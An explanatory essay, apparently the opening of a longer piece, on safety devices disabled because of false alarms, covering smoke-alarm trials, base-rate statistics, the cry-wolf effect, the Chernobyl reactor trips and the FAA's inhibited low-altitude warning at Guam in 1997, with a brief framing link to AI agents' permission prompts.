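# Safety stops switched off because of false alarms: the main cases and what they mean for AI systems

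## Safety stops, false stops and the decision to switch them off

People often switch off safety devices that interrupt them when nothing is wrong. A household smoke alarm, for example, sounds when particles reach its sensor, and near a kitchen those particles usually come from cooking. After a few false alarms someone takes out the battery, and the alarm will no longer sound for a real fire. Operators, managers and regulators have likewise at times blocked, delayed or silenced protective devices in nuclear plants, factories, oil rigs, cars and air traffic control. It also happens with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer and often ask the user's permission before certain steps. A user who has approved a hundred harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

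The evidence linking false alarms to missing batteries in smoke alarms comes from randomised trials. In *Do nuisance alarms decrease functionality of smoke alarms near the kitchen?*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned ionisation or photoelectric alarms to 628 rural homes in Iowa. Ionisation sensors generally react faster to flaming fires, but they also detect the small particles that cooking gives off. Photoelectric sensors often react faster to smouldering fires and sound less often for cooking. A volunteer firefighter on the research team replaced the old alarms and returned after 12 and 42 months to test the new ones with chemical smoke. At the last visit, 25.6% of households with ionisation alarms reported at least one false alarm near the kitchen in the past year, compared with 13.3% of those with photoelectric alarms. The tests showed that 80.0% of the ionisation alarms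 and 86.4% of the photoelectric alarms still worked. The most common fault was a missing battery. Alarms that had sounded falsely had about half the odds of still working compared with those that had not.

Households were randomly assigned a sensor type but not a number of false alarms, so that last figure may partly reflect other differences between households that set off their alarms a lot and those that don't. When the researchers added false alarms to their statistical model, the effect of sensor type shrank by a little over 15%, so false alarms seem to explain only part of the gap between the two types. However, the question about false alarms covered only the final year. An alarm that lost its battery in the first year could not have sounded in the last, so the comparison may understate the effect of false alarms.

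Other studies found a similar pattern. *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* (Mueller, Sidman and colleagues, 2008) found a wider gap among 761 households in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20% of ionisation alarms did not work, compared with 5% of photoelectric ones, and most of the failed alarms had a disconnected or missing battery. *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (Tormey, 2008), the university's account of the trial, reports that nuisance alarms were the reason residents gave most often for disconnecting the battery. *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes* (Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman, 2000) found that, in four villages, the rate of false alarms was more than eight times as high in homes with ionisation alarms as in homes with photoelectric ones. Within six months, residents had disconnected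 19% of the ionisation alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones.

The loss of protection is considerable. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), a report for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), gives 5.7 deaths per 1,000 reported home fires where a smoke alarm worked and 12.3 where there was none or it failed. (A later NFPA report puts the reduction in risk at 60%, according to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024).) The alarms may not account for all of that difference, since homes with working alarms may be safer in other ways. Among alarms that should have sounded but didn't, 43% had a missing or disconnected battery.

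### Terms

A *safety stop* is any device or rule that halts a process, or warns people to halt it, when it detects danger. The term covers alarms, automatic brakes and AI agents' permission prompts. It also covers *trips*, which shut a process down automatically when a measured value crosses a set limit, and *interlocks*, which prevent a machine from running unless a required condition is met, such as a guard being closed.

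A *false stop* happens when a safety stop acts but there is no danger. Engineers usually call this a "spurious trip" or "nuisance alarm". A *missed danger* is a real danger that does not trigger the stop. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless situations in which the stop acts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous situations in which it does not. The *detection rate* is 100% minus the false-negative rate. The *base rate* is the share of all situations checked by the stop that are dangerous.

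It can be hard to say whether a particular stop was false. When a pan starts to smoke, the alarm is a false stop for a cook who was already reaching for the pan, but a useful warning if the cook had left the room. A 2010 poll reported by Ahrens asked Americans about the last time their smoke alarm had sounded and let them choose more than one description. Normal cooking, smoking or steam had set it off for 63%, and only 5% said it had alerted them to a real fire, but 22% said it had warned them of something that could have become a fire.

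### Why most stops are false when danger is rare

Suppose a safety stop checks 1,000,000 actions, and 1 in 10,000 of them is dangerous. The stop catches 99% of the dangerous actions and wrongly fires on only 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Stop fires | Stop does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

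The stop fires 10,098 times and is correct 99 times, or just under 1%. The detector is not faulty. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false stops than there are dangerous actions.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because it adds only one right stop to the 99. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, since it leaves about 1,000 false stops and raises the share of right stops to about 9%. For half of the stops to be right, the false-positive rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, here about 1 in 10,000. This standard gets harder to meet as danger becomes rarer, so in a plant that has removed most of its hazards by other means, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false.

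*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about automatic detectors in general. The share of warnings that are correct (the positive predictive value) is often low, even when the detector is very sensitive and its warning threshold is very strict.

Field data are available from air traffic control, where computers alert a controller when two aircraft appear to be heading too close to each other (a conflict alert) or when one is flying too low. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in American en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case in West African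 upper airspace, where a system produced 315 conflict alerts over eleven months and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. Technical faults contributed to that record, so the rarity of real danger only partly explains it.

### The trade-off between false stops and missed dangers

Most detectors reduce a situation to one number, such as smoke density, vessel pressure or distance to an obstacle, and act when that number passes a limit. The readings from harmless and dangerous situations overlap. Burnt toast, for example, can produce a higher reading than the first minutes of a smouldering sofa. Wherever the designer puts the limit, some harmless situations will trigger the detector and some dangerous ones won't. Moving the limit to reduce false stops lets more dangers through.

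The size of the exchange depends on how far the two groups overlap. As an illustration, suppose that the readings for harmless and for dangerous actions each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the curves just far enough apart to give the 99% and 1% of the example above. Moving the limit then has these effects on the same million actions:

| Limit | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False stops | Share of stops that are right |
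|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Higher | 94 | 6 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Higher still | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |

At the highest limit, a stop is much more likely to reflect a real danger, but the system misses about eighteen times as many dangers. Designers of safety-critical equipment usually prefer a low limit and accept many false stops, because a missed danger is so much worse than a false stop.

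Only a better detector reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, and it often has some other drawback. Photoelectric smoke alarms give fewer false alarms near a stove than ionisation alarms, but they tend to respond more slowly to flaming fires. Ahrens describes an American product standard, due to apply from 2020, that requires manufacturers to show that an alarm resists cooking fumes and still sounds within three minutes when polyurethane foam burns. This prevents manufacturers from simply making the alarm less sensitive to everything.

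### When a person gains by switching the stop off

Whether someone keeps a safety stop on depends on what it is worth to that person, which may be very different from what it is worth to everyone together. A simple rule captures the difference. A person who weighs only their own costs keeps the stop on only if

p·d·s·H > (1 − p)·f·c

Here p is the probability that an action is dangerous (the base rate), d is the probability that the stop catches a dangerous action (the detection rate), and f is the probability that it fires on a harmless one (the false-positive rate). H is the harm that a correct stop prevents, s is the share of that harm that the person deciding expects to bear, and c is that person's loss from one false stop. The left side is the person's expected benefit per action, since each dangerous action caught spares them s·H. The right side is their expected nuisance per action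 from false stops, where 1 − p is the probability that the action is harmless.

In the earlier example, suppose the harm is $1,000,000 and a false stop costs $10, perhaps a few minutes of work. For everyone together, s is 1, so the stop is worth 0.0001 × 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $99 per action, while false stops cost 0.9999 × 0.01 × $10, or about $0.10 per action. The benefit is almost a thousand times the cost, even though 99% of the stops are false.

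Now suppose the person who decides bears only a share s of the harm. The two sides balance when s is about 0.1%, meaning that this person expects to lose about $1,000 of the million. Anyone who expects to bear less than that gains by switching the stop off, and everyone else loses $99 per action. A manager who answers for a production target but does not stand next to the machine has a small s, as does a contractor who will have left the site before anything goes wrong. Neither has to be careless or badly informed to gain from switching the stop off.

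Most people do not know the numbers, however, and their own experience will mislead them. In the example, about one stop in a hundred is correct, so around 61% of people who have seen fifty stops have never seen a correct one. It is natural for them to conclude that the stop detects nothing. This amounts to setting d at zero, and then no amount of harm will justify the nuisance.

The household smoke alarm shows where the rule is too simple. The people who decide whether to disable it sleep in the house, so their s is close to 1, and on any plausible numbers they should leave the alarm alone. Many take out the battery anyway. One likely reason is that the noise is happening now, while the fire may never come. Another is that they mean only to silence the alarm for the night, but then leave the battery in a drawer. The formula leaves out both reasons because it assumes that people weigh all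 the future consequences when they decide.

The formula also leaves out rules and conscience. Someone who cares about the other people at risk will act as though s were higher. An employer or a regulator can penalise disabling the stop, and the expected penalty then counts in favour of keeping it on. Reducing the nuisance from false stops lowers the other side of the inequality, and halving their number has the same effect as halving the nuisance of each one.

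### Forms of disabling

*Bypassing* a safety stop means making it ineffective while the process keeps running. Taking the battery out of a smoke alarm is a bypass, and so was blocking reactor trips at Chernobyl in 1986 for a test. A full bypass brings both f and d in the rule to zero, so it removes the protection along with the nuisance.

*Inhibiting* a stop means leaving detection running but blocking the automatic alarm or action that should follow. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010, the general alarm was set not to sound automatically. An inhibited system still provides information, but it protects people only if someone is watching, understands what they see and acts in time. Some smoke alarms have a hush button that briefly inhibits the alarm, silencing it without disabling it. Ahrens recommends either an alarm with this button or a photoelectric alarm for locations between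 10 and 20 feet from the stove.

A *delay* keeps the automatic action but holds it back for a set time, to give a false reading time to disappear. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a one-second delay before emergency braking. Delays remove false stops with little added risk when danger develops slowly, but when it develops quickly, some of the harm that the stop could have prevented happens during the delay.

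A *raised threshold* is harder to recognise as disabling, because the stop still works and someone can defend the new limit as a correction. Moving a smoke alarm away from the stove has much the same effect, and it is good practice because the fire code requires at least 10 feet. The decision rule shows why raising the threshold is tempting. In the example, for every million actions, moving from the original limit to the next one avoids about 9,000 false stops, which saves $90,000, but lets through about five more dangers, which cost $5,000,000. This is a large net loss overall. However, a person who bears only 1% of the harm comes out ahead, because the change saves them $90,000 and costs them $50,000. The same person would not want the stop switched off altogether, because that would pay for them only if less than 0.1% of stops were for real dangers. Raising the threshold will therefore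 attract people who would never switch the stop off.

*Blanket approval* applies to stops that ask a person for a decision. The user either approves a whole class of actions in advance or says yes to each request without reading it. In the second case, the prompt still appears and the log still records that a human agreed, so the stop will appear to be working if anyone later checks the system.

### The cry-wolf effect

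People may also leave a stop switched on but pay less attention to it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. After many false alarms, people respond to fewer alarms or respond more slowly, though the evidence for this is mixed. The effect is milder than switching the stop off, because a person who has ignored nine alarms can still respond to the tenth.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested 138 undergraduates. The students did a demanding hand-eye coordination task while aircraft cockpit alarms went off, with colours and sounds that signalled low, medium or high urgency. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other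 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

Most of the students answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. This is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who answers a quarter of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If a missed danger is much worse than a wasted response, it is best to answer every alarm, whereas matching misses three-quarters of the real dangers. However, the students had little at stake. Their least reliable alarm was also right far more often than the 1% in the worked example, and whether people would still match at such low rates is a guess.

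In a second laboratory study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a display alerted them to nearby traffic. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less and did the tracking task better. Each alert had been taking attention away from the tracking task, which is the kind of loss that c stands for in the decision rule.

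In at least one large sample, professionals at work did not show the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. (Friedman-Berg and colleagues reported 62%, but they inferred nuisance alerts partly from how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded.) Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and did not miss more of them.

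The most likely explanation is that the controllers were not relying on the alert. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, and often they had responded before it sounded. An operator whose only sign of danger is the alarm can't do that. The study also covered only five facilities, which is few for this kind of comparison, and about half of the alerts were right, so it can't establish what happens when nearly all of them are wrong.

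Studies of how drivers respond to unreliable warnings have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants looked for hazards in road scenes while hearing sound cues that were sometimes wrong. They ignored the cues whether reliability was high or low. Among the earlier simulator studies the paper reviews, some found that false alarms reduced compliance with collision warnings, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit, in that drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it failed to warn them of a real danger.

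Weather warnings have produced a similar dispute. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, cites work that supports the cry-wolf effect and work that calls it a myth. In one experiment it describes, false alarms had so little effect that the researchers found no evidence that reducing them would significantly increase compliance. The study also mentions an argument for the effect based on how forecasters behave. Floods and storms do so much more damage than needless precautions that forecasters should, on cost alone, warn far more often than they do. Their actual thresholds make sense only if each false alarm weakens the response to the next warning. This is indirect evidence, since forecasters could be wrong about how the public responds.

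## Chernobyl, 1986: reactor trips blocked for a test

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 01:23 on 26 April 1986 during a test for which the staff had disabled several protections. The investigators later withdrew the first official explanation, that one of those protections would have prevented the explosion, but it is still commonly repeated.

Both official versions come from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, in the week after Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna. It revised its view of the causes in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. INSAG-7 includes a 1991 report in which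 a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator compared the staff's actions with the plant's written procedures.

### The turbine test

Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. If the station lost outside power, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers planned to fill the gap with the turbines. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off, and its generator can still supply some power as it slows down. The test was meant to find out whether this "rundown" could drive the pumps for long enough.

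The plant should have answered that question before Unit 4 began commercial operation in December 1983. A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 failed because the generator could not maintain the required current, and further trials with modified equipment followed in 1984 and 1985. The staff scheduled the 1986 attempt for the start of a maintenance shutdown.

The operators began lowering the power early on 25 April. At 14:00, when the reactor was at about half power, the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test, and they did not resume the reduction until 23:10. At 00:28 on 26 April, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell unexpectedly from about 500 megawatts (MW) of heat to about 30 MW. The test programme called for 700 MW. The operators got the reactor back up to 200 MW by about 01:00 and decided that this was enough.

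### What the staff disabled

Operators at Unit 4 could bypass automatic trips, disable certain safety systems and suppress alarms, ordinarily by connecting jumper wires to terminals within easy reach. The operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances, and the plant had separate rules on when to switch each protection on or off.

The *emergency core cooling system* supplies water to the reactor if a pipe in the main cooling circuit breaks. At 14:00 on 25 April the staff closed its manual valves to keep its water out of the circuit during the test. They left them closed after the grid controller's request, so the system was still isolated at the time of the explosion more than 11 hours later. (INSAG-7 describes the whole period as operation at half power, although its own chronology shows the power falling again after about nine hours.)

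INSAG-1 had treated the disconnection as a violation. INSAG later learned that it was a step in the approved test programme, and that the chief engineer had the right to authorise it and had done so. The Soviet commission accepted that he could switch off the system's automatic start, but still listed the complete disconnection as a breach of the operating procedures. Both bodies concluded that the disconnection had no effect on the accident. INSAG objected to how long it lasted, because the permission was for a test, not for many hours of ordinary operation.

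The *two-turbine trip* shut the reactor down if both of its turbines stopped. The staff had already taken one turbine out of service on the afternoon of 25 April. At 00:41 the next day they disconnected the other from the grid to measure its vibrations as it slowed, and at 00:43:27 they blocked the trip. INSAG-1 had placed the blocking 40 minutes later, when the rundown test began. The plant's rules provided for blocking this trip whenever a turbine was producing less than 100 MW of electricity, so INSAG-7 describes the step as allowed, and even required.

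The *steam-drum protections* monitored the vessels in which steam separates from water. At 00:36 the operators lowered the steam pressure at which the turbine would stop from 55 to 50 kilograms per square centimetre. The rules allowed either value, and this device protected the turbine, not the reactor. A separate protection responded to the water level. At low power, the operators should have switched its limit from 1,100 mm below the reference mark to a stricter 600 mm, which would trigger a complete reactor shutdown. They did not, and the reactor did not shut down when the level fell past 600 mm after the power drop.

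INSAG-7 is inconsistent about the water-level protection. Its account of the accident (section 3) says the operators were technically in violation because they did not reset the limit. Its review of violations (section 5.2.1) says that disabling this trip would have been allowed but did not happen. The commission's report explains most of the difference. The protection stayed active throughout, but the operators left it set at 1,100 mm, which was too lax for low power. This was in effect a raised threshold, and INSAG did not think it affected the outcome.

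### Why they did it

None of the recorded reasons for these steps was a history of false trips. According to the commission, the staff had to block the two-turbine trip to disconnect the second turbine for the vibration measurements without shutting down the reactor.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, gave a related reason in an article for Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the steam pressure was falling at such low reactor power. Cutting off steam to the turbine would have steadied the pressure but also set off the trip, so the shift foreman turned the trip off. Dyatlov had a personal stake in how the accident was explained. He drew up the test programme, was in the control room that night and later went to prison, and he always maintained that the operators were given too much of the blame. But on this point his account agrees with the commission's.

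Another common explanation is that the staff wanted to keep the reactor running so that they could repeat the test if the first attempt failed. The commission did not give this as the reason for the blocking, and it is hard to reconcile with Dyatlov's account of the briefing. He wrote that everyone had agreed to press the shutdown button as soon as the rundown began, but the operator pressed it 36 seconds later, and Dyatlov did not know why the foreman had waited. The delay is weak evidence that they were keeping a second attempt open.

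On either explanation, the staff were avoiding one predictable shutdown that would have interrupted their work. They were about to stop the turbine on purpose, at a power level where the rules did not require the trip, so they would have seen the shutdown as a false stop.

The wish to avoid unwanted shutdowns had a larger influence on the reactor's design. The designers could have made the water-level protection switch to its stricter limit automatically, but the water level also drops during automatic power reductions, and the stricter limit would have turned those into complete shutdowns. So they left the switching to the operators, who failed to do it on 26 April.

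The designers reasoned similarly about the emergency protection as a whole. Because a station of this kind supplied much of its grid's electricity, they considered it unacceptable for every emergency signal to cause a rapid shutdown. They planned to drop all the rods and shut the reactor down completely only after a total loss of the electricity supply to the plant. For other faults, they planned to reduce the reactor's power in a controlled way. The commission objected that they had judged an emergency system by how well it maintained the supply of electricity to the grid.

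### The trip that "would have saved the reactor"

At the Vienna meeting, the Soviet delegation blamed the accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. INSAG found this plausible and wrote in INSAG-1 that the blocked two-turbine trip "would have saved the reactor." INSAG reasoned that the trip, if active, would have started to insert the control rods when the turbine's steam valves closed at 01:23:04. The operator did not press the shutdown button until 01:23:40, seconds before the power surge.

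INSAG-7 said that this statement no longer seemed valid, and that the trip might well have destroyed the reactor when the turbine stopped, shortly before it was actually destroyed. INSAG had since learned that, in some conditions, inserting the control rods would at first increase the power. The Soviet delegation had not mentioned this in 1986. Western analysts raised the possibility publicly when they could not reproduce the explosion from the data they had, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

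### How inserting the rods could raise the power

Engineers call this fault the *positive scram effect*; a scram is an emergency shutdown. A reactor's power rises when its reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods lower reactivity because they contain a material that absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. The cooling water in an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, also absorbs some neutrons. Graphite and steam absorb fewer, so replacing water with either raises reactivity.

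Most of the control rods had a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging below the absorber. Its purpose was to keep water out of the space that the absorber left when an operator withdrew the rod, which made the rod more effective. On 26 April this design probably worked as follows:

1. Nearly all the rods were fully withdrawn. The absorber of each one was above the core, which was 7 metres high. The graphite was in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and another 1.25 metres below.
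2. When the operator pressed the button, the rods moved down at 0.4 metres per second. The absorbers entered the top of the core and lowered the reactivity there. At the bottom, the graphite pushed out the water and raised the reactivity. This continued for about three seconds, until the graphite had filled the space.
3. In normal operation, many rods are already partly inserted, and their absorbers start to reduce the power at once. That night there were too few of them to outweigh the effect at the bottom.
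4. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the middle of the core. As a result, the top and bottom halves behaved almost like two separate reactors, and the falling power at the top did little to hold back the bottom.
5. As the power rose at the bottom, more of the water boiled. The steam raised the reactivity further, which produced more heat and more steam. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling point, so a little extra heat was enough to start this.

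The fuel overheated and burst some of the channels that held it. Pressure from the escaping steam then lifted the plate above the core and jammed the control rods about halfway down. Even without the jam, the rods would have needed 18 seconds to insert fully.

The danger depended on how much absorber was already in the core. The operators' measure of this was the *operating reactivity margin*, which expresses the available absorption as a number of standard control rods. The commission reported what later calculations showed for three values:

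| Margin (standard rods) | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong reduction in reactivity |
| About 15 | Small reduction over the first six seconds |
| 7 | Increase over the first eight seconds |

A calculation from data recorded about a minute before the shutdown gave a margin of 8. In one simulation of what followed, the power rose about thirtyfold within seconds. From 200 MW, that would be about 6,000 MW, almost twice the reactor's rated power, with most of it near the bottom of the core.

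The institute that had designed the reactor disputed part of this explanation. Its own calculations also showed the power shifting to the bottom, but the surge was too small to damage the fuel, so it concluded that something else must have contributed, such as a disturbance in the pumps. The commission replied that nobody had produced evidence of such a cause in four years. It added that the simulations were very sensitive to their starting data. Changing the initial power distribution by up to 20% could change the number of fuel assemblies that reached a critical state from 5 to 40. The institute had an obvious interest in blaming something other than its rods, but the sensitivity of the models weakens both sides' cases. INSAG wrote that the truth may never be known for certain, and called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

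### Whether a working stop would have helped

If the rod explanation is right, leaving the two-turbine trip active would not have saved the reactor. The commission thought that any emergency shutdown from about 00:30 onwards would have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. The staff blocked the trip at about 00:43. Dyatlov claimed that an immediate shutdown at the start of the rundown would only have brought the explosion forward by 36 seconds. The decision rule in the previous section assumes that a stop prevents harm when it acts on a real danger, and that assumption would not have held here.

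The operators did not know about this effect, but tests during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4 and of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania had revealed it to the designers in late 1983. The chief design organisation then told the plants that it intended to allow no more than 150 of a reactor's 211 rods to be fully withdrawn, with the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody added this limit to the operating procedures, and the commission later doubted that it would have been strict enough.

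One existing safety stop, a rule in the written procedures, might have made a difference. It required an immediate shutdown if the operating reactivity margin fell to 15 rods. At 07:10 on 25 April the plant's computer showed 13.2 rods, but the staff kept the reactor running. The commission assumed they had broken the rule deliberately. Dyatlov replied that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods, so the true margin was at least 15. In any case, the margin recovered during the day, and this episode did not cause the accident.

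By 01:00 on 26 April the margin was below 15 rods again, this time dangerously. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, took several minutes to produce each result, and became unreliable during the test. There was no alarm or automatic trip for a low margin. The staff believed the limit was meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed, and did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. A trip set well above 15 rods would probably have shut the reactor down safely, because inserting the rods would still have lowered the reactivity from the start. After the accident, the Soviet authorities raised the minimum to 30 rods and gave the operators a display of the margin.

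INSAG still criticised the operators for changing the test conditions on the spot when they could not reach 700 MW, and for leaving the control rods where they could not stop the reactor quickly. It also wrote that disabling protection "seems to have been regarded rather lightly", both by the operators and in the procedures, and gave the long isolation of the emergency cooling system as an example. The commission saw a wider cause in the incentives and penalties at most Soviet nuclear plants, which encouraged staff to put electricity production ahead of safety when the two conflicted. INSAG later heard that RBMK plants had redesigned their control rods, prohibited bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power, and made a bypass require two keys.

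### Real warnings mistaken for false ones

Supposed false alarms are part of Chernobyl's history, but they occurred at earlier shutdowns. In a reply to INSAG-7, also published in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov wrote that operators had sometimes noticed two alarms just after an emergency shutdown, one for power that was too high and one for power that was rising too fast. Neither made sense while the control rods were going in, so the operators assumed both were false.

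Dyatlov came to believe that the earlier alarms had been real, and that the rods had briefly driven up the power each time. On 26 April the same two alarms appeared three seconds after the operator pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov said nobody had found the earlier surges because the fast detectors that triggered the alarms had no automatic recorder, and the system that did record the power reacted too slowly to pick up a short surge.

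This claim suits Dyatlov's case against the designers, and he gave no dates or number of incidents. But he was not alone in making it. V. P. Volkov led a group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific responsibility for the reactor. In a 1987 report quoted by the Soviet commission, he criticised the power ministry for paying too little attention to repeated unusual signals from the same two protections after emergency shutdowns. Volkov had blamed the design since the first week after the accident, so he was not neutral either, but he had no part in the operators' decisions that night. The 1983 tests also confirm that inserting the rods could raise reactivity. At least some of the alarms were therefore plausibly real, but how many is unknown.

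The reactor was already shutting down, so a false alarm did the operators no harm. They had no need to silence these alarms and little to gain from finding out what had caused them.

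## Guam, 1997: a low-altitude warning switched off by the aviation authority

False alarms had no part in the decision to block the reactor trip at Chernobyl. On Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, they were the reason for blocking a warning system that told air traffic controllers when an aircraft was flying too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had blocked almost all of the system's alerts there by 6 August 1997, when Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. (The aviation news site FlightGlobal gives 229. The official count leaves out a passenger who died of injuries more than 30 days later.)

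The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the accident and published its full account in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

### How the warning works

The minimum safe altitude warning system is software in the computers that process radar data for controllers. An aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers signals from the radar, reports the aircraft's altitude. The software compares this altitude, and the one it predicts for the next part of the flight, with a stored map of the terrain around the airport. If the aircraft is too low or soon will be, the software alerts the controller, who is supposed to make sure the crew are warned, since the system has no direct link to the cockpit.

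A landing aircraft has to come close to the ground, so a single safe altitude for the whole area would cause an alert at every landing. The software therefore has special limits for a rectangular area around the runway and its approach path. For aircraft approaching Guam, the system could use a sloping limit just below the normal descent path.

The FAA developed the system after Eastern Air Lines flight 401 crashed near Miami in 1972. A controller had noticed that his radar showed the aircraft at only 900 feet, and he asked the crew about their progress. The reading was correct, but the crew answered at once and sounded untroubled, and he knew that the equipment sometimes showed wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps of the radar. He concluded that the aircraft was in no immediate danger. The FAA began adding the automatic warning to its radar computers in 1977.

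### The 54-mile inhibition

The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990, and it covered everything within 55 nautical miles (102 km) of the airport radar. In March 1993, FAA technicians developed a new version of the software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles. This left a ring one nautical mile wide, or 3.6% of the original area. Guam is about 30 miles long, so none of it was in the ring. The NTSB described the system as "almost completely useless". The radar stayed on, so controllers could still see an aircraft's altitude on their screens if they looked.

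The radar centre on Guam requested the change, the FAA's regional office approved it, and the agency's technical centre in New Jersey modified the software. The FAA said this was a temporary way to reduce nuisance alerts, but when the NTSB asked for documents giving the reasons, the agency could not explain the specific reason. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a summary of the accident, attributes the change to "reliability concerns". The general motive is therefore well established, but there is no published figure for how many false alerts the controllers were getting beforehand.

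After the accident, the FAA adjusted the system and switched it back on, and controllers then had about 18 nuisance alerts a day, or one every 80 minutes. At that rate, the inhibition would have prevented about 16,000 false alerts over the roughly 900 days it was in force. The true number was probably higher, because the system had not yet been adjusted. If each of the 16,000 alerts had taken half a minute to check, controllers would have spent about 135 hours checking them.

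The time mattered to the controllers because a false alert could interrupt their most important work. An FAA official testified that responding to a low-altitude alert could in some circumstances rank equally with keeping aircraft apart. In the decision rule, s was small for everyone who took part in the change, because the people who would die if a real alert was missing were on the aircraft. Real alerts must also have been so rare that a controller could work at Guam for years without seeing one.

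### Why it stayed in place

The technical centre delivered the modified software in January 1994, and it went into operation in February 1995. The inhibition was still in place two and a half years later, although the FAA had had several chances to notice the problem.

The FAA already had a policy against blocking alerts over large areas. In 1989 a USAir jet approaching Kansas City descended too early and struck four power cables. The warning system there gave no alert, because the aircraft was in an area where the FAA had blocked alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. In October 1993 the FAA replied that it had added guidance on this to its rules. The NTSB closed the matter in January 1994, the same month the technical centre delivered the new software to Guam.

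In July 1995 FAA evaluators inspected the Guam radar centre and reported that the warning was inhibited. They listed this as an "informational" item, which required no correction, because the FAA had no established policy for operating the system. They wrote that delivery of a new digital terrain map had been delayed from April to August. They also mentioned a notice to pilots about the inhibition, but neither the NTSB nor the FAA could find one later, and the FAA said it would not normally issue a notice for this.

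A national review that year also failed to correct the problem. After a crash at Dulles airport near Washington, the NTSB had asked the FAA to check the local settings of every such warning system in the country. According to FAA records, Guam's system was reviewed in July 1995. In January 1996 the FAA reported that it had reviewed all 190 facilities and verified that the approach areas were correctly aligned.

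New software went into operation at Guam in April 1996 with the same 54-mile inhibition. Evaluators inspected the centre again a year later but did not mention the inhibition in their report. On 18 July 1997, less than three weeks before the crash, the FAA briefed the Guam staff on how to respond to low-altitude alerts, as part of a national programme.

FAA rules allowed a facility to inhibit the warning temporarily and called for a brief written report to headquarters. But nothing at Guam set a date for ending the inhibition. It also caused no problems that would remind anyone it was in place, since its only everyday effect was fewer interruptions.

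### The last two minutes of the flight

Flight 801 approached Guam from Seoul after midnight, in rain. A landing aircraft normally follows two radio signals from the airport, one for direction and one, called the glideslope, for the angle of descent. Guam's glideslope had been out of service since 7 July while the FAA rebuilt it, so the crew had to descend in steps. They were supposed to stay above 2,000 feet until they were 1.6 nautical miles from a radio beacon on Nimitz Hill, and then above 1,440 feet until they passed the beacon, which was 3.3 nautical miles from the runway.

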